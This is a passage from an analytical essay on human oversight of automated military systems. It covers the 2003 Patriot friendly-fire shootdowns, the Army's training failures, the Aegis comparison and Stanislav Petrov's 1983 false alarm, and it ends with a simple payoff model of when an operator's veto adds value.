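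Hawley also criticized his own profession. He reviewed the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot from the mid-1980s onward and found that they dealt largely with controls, displays and symbols. None discussed whether a crew could effectively supervise a system that had become largely automatic, and none mentioned the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed it widely. When assessors noticed crews making mistakes, they usually classed them as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed. Hawley's warning therefore never appeared in the documents that the Army used to judge whether Patriot was fit for service.

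### Identification, data links and trust

The Defense Science Board put the causes in a different order. It listed the failure of IFF first, the lack of a shared air picture second, and then Patriot's automatic operation and the training that went with it.

The Board based its reasoning on the number of aircraft flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over about 60 Patriot batteries in the 30-day campaign, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare failure would probably cause a shootdown somewhere. Patriot's rate was low, at roughly one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 sorties. The Board wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF mode and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

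The Army's Center for Lessons Learned had reached a similar view in 2003. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes its briefing, which rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". In earlier exercises, aircraft transponders had jammed because they received too many queries. Communications were a "choke point", and not every unit could always see the shared air picture. The briefing favoured procedural methods such as safe areas for friendly aircraft, which still work when a transponder fails.

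The same briefing supports Hawley on one point. For twelve years the Army had trained the officers who controlled Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against the automatic mode. In air defence, however, an autonomous unit is usually one that has lost contact with its headquarters and must fight alone, so the advice may have been mainly about communications. The battery that shot down the Tornado was nearly in that situation.

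For the Tornado, the Board's order seems right. A reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the shot no matter how much the crew trusted their computer. The F-18 is a harder case for this view because, if Hawley is right that the computer was tracking something that did not exist, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query. A better data link might have shown the crews that friendly jets were nearby, but only if someone had looked before the launchers fired.

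Doubting the computer is also of limited use to a crew that has nothing to check it against. Echo Battery's officers ignored fifteen missile tracks the day after the F-18 was lost. They had mainly switched from believing the screen to disbelieving it, and they still needed better information to tell a false track from a real one.

This is a good reason to fix the equipment first. But the Board admitted it was puzzled why the IFF problem, familiar from many exercises, had never received enough support for a lasting fix. Crews could not count on reliable IFF soon. In the meantime, the Army could have taught them, at little cost, that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile and that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles.

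### Where automation is needed

The Board also judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the Board thought the ninth probable. None of the missiles caused injuries or damage. They were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight, but they had a short range, and Patriot had to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

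Crews that trusted the system also made the nine interceptions, so if the training is to blame for the two shootdowns, it deserves some credit for the interceptions. A crew that stopped to question every track might have saved the Tornado but let a missile fall on a camp full of soldiers.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode. He thinks it is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many missiles at once that people cannot keep up. If twenty missiles arrived within a minute, for example, a crew that had to approve each shot would have three seconds for each. It would probably approve them all without checking or run out of time, so requiring its consent would add delay and hardly any judgment.

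The Army's mistake was to prepare crews for that attack and then send them to a very different war. The Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, crews should have double-checked a missile symbol whenever they had time. Hawley recommends that crews learn from experience when to rely on the system and when to check it. This is harder than always trusting or always doubting it, because they have to notice when the situation has changed.

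### The Army and the Navy

The Navy's Aegis can do much the same things as the Army's Patriot, but the two services have used their systems differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the systems' modes. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules the crew can switch on for the computer to follow.

| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
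| Points out threats and leaves the firing to a person | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army developed a bias towards trusting the system, while the Navy developed one towards trusting people. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews in routines. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the computer is in automatic mode. The Navy also taught them that the equipment could fail.

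The evidence for this last claim is weaker than it looks. It comes from a 1991 Navy training manual, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed it would treat the aircraft as hostile even while doubting the equipment.

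The comparison also cannot show which service's approach is safer, because the Vincennes was one ship in a gun battle, while the Patriot crews were spread across dozens of batteries with many friendly aircraft overhead. It does show that similar equipment can fail in different ways depending on the crew's habits, such as whether they believe the computer, as the Patriot crews did, or each other, as the Vincennes crew did.

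A service that leaves more of the decision to its sailors also depends more on how well it has trained them. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment in the case of the Gettysburg, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an American jet in 2024.

Unlike Hawley, Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, also describes people as "in the loop" in both shootdowns, but without an understanding of how the system worked. The British inquiry's account of the Tornado shootdown fits semi-automatic operation better than Hawley's automatic version.

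If that version is right, a ban on the automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew had to consent and did. Hawley's broader argument would still hold. He wrote that an automated system is "de facto" fully automated in the hands of an inadequately trained crew, and this would apply whichever setting the crew had chosen.

### The reprimand

The Army's board concluded that the tactical director in the F-18 case had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor, and it wanted a general to reprimand him. Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley called the board's conclusion an obvious example of hindsight bias, since the board knew when it weighed the evidence that the missile was not real.

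The board's position has some merit. An officer in charge of a weapon ought to know what his orders will make it do. If he expects no penalty for a mistaken shot, but thinks a missile he fails to stop will kill his own soldiers, he has good reason to let the system fire. The threat of a reprimand might slightly offset this.

But a penalty can only improve decisions that a person is able to make well. The same board had found that the Army trained Patriot crews to too low a standard, which undermines its case against the director. He would have had seconds to act against everything he had learned about the system, and a reprimand would not have made the next director any better at doing so.

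Hawley holds responsible the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures, and trained and commanded its crews. This spreads responsibility across so many people, over so many years, that none of them has to do anything about it. Yet blaming the last person at the controls can hide a fault that will cause another accident. The Navy first blamed the crew after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing*.

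Hawley's account of Army testing suggests that the Army had a firmer process for fixing equipment than for fixing training. When a test exposed faulty equipment, the Army required the programme's manager to submit a repair plan, and an independent evaluator checked its progress. If the problem was poor training, the evaluator believed he had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible. He could inform them of the problem, but they did not have to reply.

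### What changed after 2003

Hawley's team recommended that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire, and that the Army develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations and wanted training to include confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army did make changes, and Hawley thinks the most important may be its acceptance that Patriot is not always right. It increased oversight of decisions to fire and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. It also began to teach operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. That training gives a crew a better chance of catching a mistake, provided they have time to use it during an engagement.

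New software, PDB-6, was supposed to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed. It came with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion's command post that would take over the decision to fire from the smaller crews. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Such a team can draw on more information than two people in a van, but the Vincennes had one too, and its extra people mostly repeated one another's mistake.

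The Army prepared a unit to test the new arrangement from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Crews completed the training without reaching the required performance, and in the test they again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that such shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

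The test supports Hawley's view that better software would not solve the problem without better training. But its results are hard to interpret because, as Hawley points out, when crews are poorly prepared, nobody can tell how much of a bad result is due to them and how much to the equipment. The organisers also rewrote parts of the test to work around what the crews could not do, which probably made the results look better than they were.

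The Army's evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. Hawley's team still came under heavy pressure to support the software's release, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The request for release mostly left out the human errors.

Ten years later, in 2017, Hawley still found the reforms incomplete. Training courses were not much longer than before, and soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

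The Air Force also still held the authority to approve every Patriot shot, as it had since the F-18 was lost. This rule gave the decision to people with a wider view of the friendly aircraft in the area. Hawley objected that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask them. The 2003 war never tested the rule, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The 2026 war with Iran was a much harder test, part of what Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes as the largest air and missile defence fight in American history. By July the United States had used about two-thirds of its pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors, according to an analysis reported in Oliverio's *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). The Air Force could hardly have approved every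 shot individually, so commanders probably delegated the authority in some form, but it is unclear what rules the crews followed.

Friendly aircraft were again at risk. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is unclear which weapon was used, so Patriot may not have been involved. In December, after one American aircraft shot down another, the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

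The Army planned to merge its air and missile defence jobs into a single new specialty from 1 October 2026 and hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers before then, according to *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026). The change could let soldiers build up experience in air defence over a whole career. It could also require them to learn more equipment in the same time, so that they know less about each system's weaknesses. The effect will depend largely on how long the Army trains them and how long it then keeps them at the console.

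## Petrov: grounds for doubt and the power to act on them

Before 2003, the U.S. Army told its Patriot crews little about where their computer was likely to go wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, knew his system's faults unusually well because he spent most of his working days dealing with them. He was deputy head of the department for combat algorithms at Serpukhov-15, a secret station south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2010) describes him as more of an engineer than a soldier. Petrov normally worked as an analyst in a nearby building, but twice a month he took a shift as duty commander to keep up with how the system ran.

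He was on one of those shifts when the alarm sounded, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Most accounts give this date, but Hoffman writes that the shift began on the evening of the 26th, which would put the alarm on the 27th.

Nearly everything the public knows about the next few minutes comes from interviews Petrov gave over many years, which differ on some important points. The history of the satellites rests on more sources. Podvig (2002) pieced it together in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* from orbital data and Russian publications. For the system's malfunctions and software problems, he relied on the memoirs of a Soviet general, Yu. V. Votintsev.

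### Watching the edge of the Earth

The satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye". A rocket motor gives off strong infrared light, but sunlit ground and cloud are also bright in infrared, and the first Soviet satellites couldn't pick out the flame against that background when looking straight down. The designers therefore had each satellite look across the rim of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear as a bright point against black space. Podvig calculated that this worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from a missile at the end of its powered flight.

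Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to 39,700 and back, twice a day. It had the right view of the American missile bases for about six hours in every 24, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites. The Soviet Union had seven in place when it put the system on combat duty in 1982, and for most of the day more than one could watch the bases. According to Podvig, the designers intended this overlap partly to reduce the chance that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, would blind every satellite on watch at once. It is unclear whether a second satellite had a view of the bases when Petrov's alarm sounded.

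On the ground, the M-10 supercomputer compared each bright object with the known features of a rocket flare and discarded those that didn't match. A satellite usually picked up 15 to 20 such objects. Hoffman writes that there were more than 30 that night, which Petrov attributed to the satellite on watch being the most sensitive in the fleet. The satellites also carried a visible-light telescope as a backup. Its images were so dim that the operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could make anything out.

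Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out how sunlight could have been mistaken for a launch. (Postol is the physicist who suggested that radar ghosts had caused Patriot's error.) They found that the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in a straight line just as the siren went off. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. In this alignment, high clouds over Malmstrom could have acted as mirrors and sent far more light into the satellite's sensors.

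The designers expected the shallow viewing angle to reduce glare, because light from near the ground would cross a long stretch of air that absorbs infrared. But high clouds lie above much of that air. The alignment also occurs only near an equinox, so the problem had had few chances to appear in the system's first year or so on duty.

Forden and colleagues describe the cloud explanation as a guess. In his history, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections from the Sun. Both explanations can be true, since the software was supposed to filter out glare.

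If they are right, sunlight on clouds caused all five launch reports that night, with the computer reporting another missile each time the light caught a different cloud. The later reports should then have added little to anyone's confidence in the first, much as a second Patriot radar added little when both could make the same mistake.

### One missile, then five

At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. A light came on at one American base on the wall map, and the system rated the warning as highly reliable. About a dozen operators jumped up and looked at Petrov, who sat behind a window overlooking the floor. He told them to sit down and check the system.

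The full check would take ten minutes. A missile from the United States would take about 35 minutes to arrive, and Petrov's superiors would want his opinion long before the check was finished. He looked at the telescope data and saw no missile. The specialists in the darkened room saw none either. He then telephoned the duty officer at the headquarters that oversaw the whole early-warning system and said, "I am reporting to you: this is a false alarm." The officer answered "Got it" and did not ask for his reasons.

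Two minutes after the first alarm, with Petrov still on the telephone, the system reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The panel now read "MISSILE ATTACK", and the computer automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov told the duty officer again that it was a false alarm.

A common version of the story leaves out the telephone calls in Hoffman's account. In the BBC's 2017 obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, he keeps the alarm from his superiors. In DePastino's account, written for an American veterans' group, he does nothing instead of picking up the phone. But in the BBC's interview *Stanislav Petrov*, published four years before the obituary, he calls the duty officer at army headquarters and reports a malfunction. Hoffman's version is more detailed and agrees with that interview, so it is probably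 right. In his account, Petrov contradicts the computer's warning twice rather than leaving it unchallenged by staying silent.

The accounts also differ on how long he took. According to the website Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide. An endnote to a reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), draws on an earlier interview with Hoffman and places his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. The shorter figure fits the sequence of calls better, because the check would have taken ten minutes and he did not wait for it.

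### The reasons he gave

Over the years Petrov gave at least five reasons for his judgment. One way to compare them is to ask what he would have observed in a real attack by hundreds of missiles, and then in a real attack by five.

| What Petrov knew or saw | Kind of reason | In a real attack by hundreds | In a real attack by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reported one launch, then five | Background knowledge | Many more reports | The same |
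| Nobody saw a missile through the telescope | Partly independent evidence | Probably visible flames | Perhaps visible flames |
| Ground radar showed nothing | Independent evidence, but too early to help | The same at first | The same at first |
| The signal had passed 28 or 29 checks | The system's own output | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| The system was new and had many faults | Distrust of the system | The same | The same |

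The reason Petrov gave most consistently for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a nuclear war to begin with a massive strike, because an attacker would want to destroy as many Soviet weapons as possible before they could be used. When the screen showed only one missile, he also considered an accidental or unauthorised launch, but thought the safeguards made that unlikely. Two minutes later the count had risen to five, which might have shaken him, but a massive attack should have produced far more reports by then.

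This reasoning matched what the Soviet Union had built the system to do. Podvig concludes that the system mainly had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate, and did not have to detect isolated launches.

Soviet leaders did fear a smaller surprise attack, in which a few missiles might be enough to kill them before they could leave the Kremlin. But Montana was a poor place to launch one from, because the missiles would take 35 minutes to arrive. The Pershing II missiles the United States planned to put in Europe would have been much closer. Petrov's assumption was therefore sound for the attack shown on his screen, but it would have been less safe for an attack from Germany.

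Petrov's rule also worked only because the computer's mistake was small. In June 1980, American warning displays had shown far larger numbers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, reconstructs the false alarms from declassified documents. On 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, and within minutes it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A 47-cent computer chip had caused the errors by putting the digit 2 into messages at random. An officer who relied on Petrov's rule would have had no reason to doubt a display of 2,020 missiles.

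The telescope was Petrov's best evidence from outside the infrared system, because a fault in the infrared sensor or software would not affect its image. But it was on the same satellite and looked in the same direction, so a bright enough reflection might also have appeared in it and seemed to confirm the launch. Its image was empty, which was a real reason to doubt the warning. The operators could still have missed a real flame, because the images were dim and the bases under watch would pass from daylight into dusk during the shift, a time of day that often confused the satellites and computers.

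Ground radar would have been much stronger evidence, because it works on a different physical principle and would have tracked the missiles themselves. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions that the radars had detected nothing, alongside Petrov's doubts about the satellites. But this was a weak reason for his first decision, because it came too early. The radars could not detect anything beyond the Earth's curve, so they would pick up a missile only in the last 7 to 15 minutes of its flight, depending on the estimate. Even in a real attack they would have shown nothing for the first 20 minutes or more, and Petrov decided within five. According to Hoffman's account, he knew it was probably too early for the radars to show anything.

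Petrov had to wait for the confirmation he lacked when he telephoned. He told the BBC that he realised 23 minutes later that nothing had happened. By then the first missiles would have been in radar range or close to it, so the radars had become a useful check.

Petrov's remark about the checks is harder to interpret. He told the BBC that once the computer had identified a target, the signal had to pass 28 or 29 "security levels", and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. The alert struck him as suspiciously strong and clear. Most people would think a signal that passed every check was more likely to be genuine, and the system rated this one as highly reliable. But Petrov may have had good grounds for doubt, because he and his team had watched many American and Soviet test launches through the satellites and he knew what a real one looked like on his screens. If real launches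 usually failed a check or two at that time of day, a perfect result would have been odd. He would have needed to know how often that happened, and the interview does not cover this. Hoffman does not mention Petrov's doubt about the checks.

Distrust of the system is a different sort of reason, because it would have been just as strong if the missiles had been real. It justified giving less weight to any alarm from the system, but Petrov could not use it to tell whether this one was false. He had plenty of reasons to distrust Oko. The military had put it into service before it was ready and told the staff to work around its faults. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried a package that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed that way.

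Petrov knew the conditions in which the system tended to go wrong, which was more useful than general suspicion. He knew that dusk confused it, and before the alarm he had noticed that the satellite was showing an unusual number of bright objects. Echo Battery's officers had only a general suspicion of their Patriot system when they ignored the missile tracks on its screen.

None of this made him certain. He told Hoffman of "a funny feeling in my gut". Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50 and told the BBC that he had never been absolutely sure. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* quotes him as having been "only 50/50" when he realised that he had to decide. If he had found the argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles conclusive, he would have given better odds. Petrov may have tidied up his reasons after he knew that he was right, as people commonly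 do, or he may have believed each of them without trusting any of them enough to be sure.

Petrov shared none of this doubt with his superiors. He told the duty officer flatly that the alarm was false, without giving reasons or odds. Headquarters accepted his conclusion at once, whereas Lieutenant Montford's warning aboard the Vincennes, also given without reasons, had no effect. Petrov had the standing of the duty commander, and he was telling headquarters something it presumably wanted to hear.

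The table also helps show whether his veto was effective. In a real attack by hundreds of missiles, the reports would have kept coming and the telescope would probably have shown flames. It is hard to believe he would still have called it a false alarm. His judgment could therefore distinguish the false warning he received from a real warning of the kind of attack he had trained for. But in a real attack by five missiles, he would have seen nearly what he saw that night, apart perhaps from a faint flame in the telescope, and would probably have made the same call. And if the computer had wrongly reported 2,000 missiles, he might well have believed it.

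### What his job allowed him to do

Petrov had no authority to launch anything or forbid a launch. Forden and colleagues write that his station validated satellite warnings before they went on to the main early-warning command centre. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig places him several layers down the chain of command, in a post that monitored data. Above him were other command centres, including those of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and finally the national leadership.

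These descriptions seem to conflict over whether a warning could leave the station without Petrov's agreement. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically. Forden and colleagues thought the five reports might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for information. According to the endnote to the 2001 reprint, an alert had already reached General Staff headquarters while Petrov was still trying to understand what was happening. In Hoffman's book, the automatic signal came after the additional launches.

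Hoffman's sequence would explain most of the disagreement. Petrov might have had some control over what his superiors heard about the first launch, but when the computer reported several launches, it alerted them directly. On that reading, his power shrank within two minutes. He held something close to a veto by consent when the warning was of one missile, since headquarters was waiting for him to validate it. By the time it was of five, he had less than a veto by exception, because he could contradict the warning but not withdraw it.

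The default outcome was therefore a warning to the General Staff, not a missile launch. If Petrov had fainted at his desk, the General Staff would have received a warning of five missiles, marked as highly reliable, without comment from the station that produced it. Officers there would have telephoned Serpukhov-15, and one of Petrov's subordinates would have had to answer. The early-warning headquarters also oversaw the radars, so some 20 to 28 minutes after the supposed launch, somebody would have noticed that they showed no missiles.

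If Petrov's job was to validate warnings, he must have been allowed to find one invalid, although his admirers often describe him as a man who broke the rules. An entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, says he "defied Soviet military protocol". Korducki also reports, citing Podvig, that false alarms were fairly common and that the Soviet military had procedures for verifying them. However, Petrov gave his verdict before his crew had finished the check, and stated as fact something he only believed. It is unclear whether his written orders allowed this.

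Petrov still took a considerable risk. The Soviet military was proud of having a computer make the assessment, and he, a lieutenant colonel, was telling his superiors that the computer was wrong. Podvig, who doubts that Petrov prevented a war, told Korducki that it took "courage and guts".

American officers had far better evidence in June 1980 and made less use of it. NORAD, the command that received data from all the American warning sensors, told Strategic Air Command that it had detected no attack. The data that Strategic Air Command received directly from some of the sensors showed no attack either, but it still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The incident lasted 33 minutes, and three days later the same fault sent the crews to their aircraft again. The post on Podvig's website suggests that officers followed the procedures despite the evidence because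 the people who wrote them had assumed that an attack could come at any minute. Petrov said that he did not trust his display, although the post notes that no item on the checklist allowed an operator to say so.

### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

Many accounts credit Petrov with saving the world. Russia Matters, for example, calls a counter-strike the natural response to such a warning and his decision the thing that prevented it. For that to be true, four things must hold:

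1. Without his reports, his immediate superiors would have accepted the warning as genuine.
2. Nobody between them and the Soviet leaders would have found the mistake in time.
3. The leaders would have ordered a nuclear strike because of the satellite warning, before radar had confirmed it and before any warhead had exploded.
4. The armed forces would have carried out the order, and the United States would have retaliated.

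The fourth step needs little argument. Petrov's telephone call offers some support for the first step, because an officer who accepted "false alarm" without asking why might have accepted "genuine attack" just as readily.

The second step is more doubtful. Officers at several command centres would have seen a report of only five missiles, and they could have reasoned as Petrov did. They had also dealt with false alarms before, as on 25 December 1982, when strong radio noise from the Sun produced missile warnings at the Sevastopol and Balkhash radar stations. But few of these officers can have known the satellites' faults as well as Petrov did.

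Most of the dispute is about the third step. The claim about Petrov holds only if Soviet leaders would have retaliated on a warning alone. According to Physics Today, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if the United States had attacked, which is surely right but concerns a real attack.

Podvig thinks the Soviet leaders would not have launched. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. He says they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and would have ordered the launch itself only after direct evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Russia has also officially said that a launch decision could not rest on a single warning system.

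Any nuclear power would want others to believe an official position of this kind, so it is weak evidence on its own. Podvig's research on what the Soviet Union built is stronger evidence. Oko watched only the missile bases on American territory. Its designers left out missiles launched from submarines because they did not think these alone could destroy the Soviet strategic forces. A country that planned to rely on firing before the first warhead landed would probably have wanted to detect every incoming missile. The Soviet Union instead seems to have planned to survive an attack with enough weapons left to retaliate.

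A reasonable objection is that leaders who were always going to wait for explosions had no obvious need for satellite warning. Satellites added 10 to 15 minutes to the warning that radar could give, and the Soviet Union spent a great deal of money and effort to get those minutes. Hoffman describes their purpose as giving the leaders more time to decide what to do. The leaders may have needed the extra time to issue the preliminary command, ready the forces and get out of the Kremlin, but it would also have let them fire early if they had wanted to. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote in 2000 that it was unclear what arrangements for authorising a launch were in place at the time.

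The state of the leadership makes the question harder. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and soon afterwards announced a programme to shoot down missiles from space. Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before Petrov's alarm, killing 269 people. According to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had kidney failure, and Hoffman calls him paranoid. A plan that requires leaders to wait for nuclear explosions is hard to follow if they expect the first one to kill them.

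Even if they had kept to the plan, a confirmed warning would have made war somewhat more likely. The preliminary command was meant to remove an obstacle to launching, so after it, another mistake, such as a false report of an explosion, could have done much more damage than on an ordinary night. The United States might also have noticed Soviet forces getting ready and begun to prepare its own.

The American false alarm of 3 June 1980 suggests how far such preparations can go. The duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a higher-level conference and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although, according to one report to the Senate, every command post was already convinced that the data were wrong. The episode is also somewhat reassuring, because the crews stood down and nothing worse happened. But the Americans were less afraid of a surprise attack than the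 Soviets were, and their officers had sensor data to calm them.

If Petrov had mistakenly confirmed the warning, the most likely result would therefore have been a frightening half-hour in Moscow that ended when the radars detected no missiles. Nuclear war was possible but much less likely. His reports probably removed a small risk of an enormous disaster, which is a good reason to admire them, though it is less than the popular story claims. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react, so what they would have done does not make his decision less admirable.

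### Questioned, praised and reprimanded

Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him. He said they promised him a reward, which never came. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, they later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. Hoffman describes him holding a microphone in one hand and a telephone in the other during the alarm. If the missing paperwork was a log of those minutes, having both hands full would explain why he had not kept one.

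Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, the investigators tried to blame human error because they did not want to admit that the military had rushed faulty equipment into service. Petrov told interviewers that the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. He was describing people who had treated him badly, but his account is plausible. Officials acknowledged the faults among themselves, since the defence minister reportedly had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

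Petrov retired early and later had a nervous breakdown. In 2001 he was living on a pension of about $55 a month, and *Peace Magazine* asked its readers to donate to him. He died in May 2017, but his death did not become widely known until that September. He received the Future of Life Award posthumously in 2018.

The reprimand could only have made the next duty commander more cautious about disagreeing with the computer. An officer who confirms a false warning can say that the system rated it highly reliable, but one who rejects it has to defend his own judgment. Petrov's experience suggested that even being right might not protect him.

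The repairs were more sensible. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, fixed above a point on the equator. Its position over the Atlantic gave it a very different view of the American bases. Forden and colleagues reasoned that sunlight could not reflect towards both kinds of satellite at once, so at least one view would always be free of glare. Later duty commanders could compare the two views. This gave them the independent evidence that Petrov had mostly lacked, and they no longer needed to be experts on the software to use it. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

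### If the missiles had been real

Petrov correctly reported a false alarm, but he had not finished the check, he told headquarters he was sure when he was not, and he relied on radars that could not yet have detected anything. If an American commander had somehow launched five missiles that night and Petrov had made the same report for the same reasons, critics would point to these faults, and people would now remember him, if at all, as the officer who ignored a highly reliable warning because it did not match his training.

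The public also hears only stories like his, in which the warning was false, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held more than 3,000 conferences about possible missile launches, and none of them concerned an attack on the United States. An officer who had ruled out an attack each time without looking at his screen would always have been right. A perfect record of rejecting false alarms is therefore no evidence that someone could recognise a real attack.

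Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are better evidence of his judgment than the fact that he was right. He had noticed details that did not fit a massive attack. An officer who always said "false alarm" would also have been right, but would not have bothered to look for them.

The dispute over what Petrov prevented also affects how much harm he could have done. If Podvig is right that the leaders would have waited for explosions, the Soviet Union would have lost some time to prepare if he had dismissed a real attack by five missiles, but most of its forces would have survived to retaliate. In that case, Petrov could not have started a war by confirming a false warning or lost one by rejecting a true one. If the leaders were ready to launch in response to a satellite warning, he may have saved the world, but he would also have been risking his country's ability to retaliate. His admirers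 therefore cannot consistently credit him with saving the world while assuming that he risked little.

It would help to know how other officers would have acted in his place. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and the article quotes him as saying it was lucky that he was on duty. He may have been right that a colleague would have confirmed the warning. But his colleagues never faced the same warning of five launches, and the claim that they would have failed comes from Petrov himself, who made the right decision.

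## How much a veto is worth: base rates, evidence and the off-switch game

A small model is enough to work out when a partial veto, which stops some wrong shots and some right ones, does more good than harm.

### The value of a veto

Suppose a system proposes to fire at a track. Let *U* be the payoff from firing, measured against zero for holding fire. It is positive if the track is a real missile and negative if it is a friendly aircraft. Without a veto, whoever sets up the system has to choose one rule for all such proposals, either to fire or to hold fire. The better of these rules has an average payoff of max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the average. A person who always knew what the track was would allow the good shots and stop the bad ones, for an average payoff of E[max(*U*, 0)]. His veto is worth the difference:

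E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose nine in ten proposals to fire concern real missiles and the rest concern friendly aircraft. Intercepting a missile gains 10 units, and shooting down a friendly aircraft loses 40. Firing every time is then worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 units per proposal. If a perfectly informed operator vetoes every shot at a friendly aircraft, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the veto adds 4 units per proposal.

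A person who learns nothing beyond the proposal adds no value. Whether he approves every shot, refuses every shot or tosses a coin, the result is worth at most 5 units on average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a person whose choices are unrelated to the payoff. Such choices produce a mixture of acting and not acting, which on average cannot beat the better of the two.

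Real operators know something but make mistakes. Let *h* be the probability that an operator stops a wrong shot, and *f* the probability that he stops a right one. Compared with firing every time, his veto changes the average payoff by

0.1 × 40 × *h* − 0.9 × 10 × *f* = 4*h* − 9*f*

| Operator | *h* | *f* | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every target | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| Stops half the wrong shots and a tenth of the right ones | 0.5 | 0.1 | +1.1 |
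| Stops half the wrong shots and three-tenths of the right ones | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | −5 |

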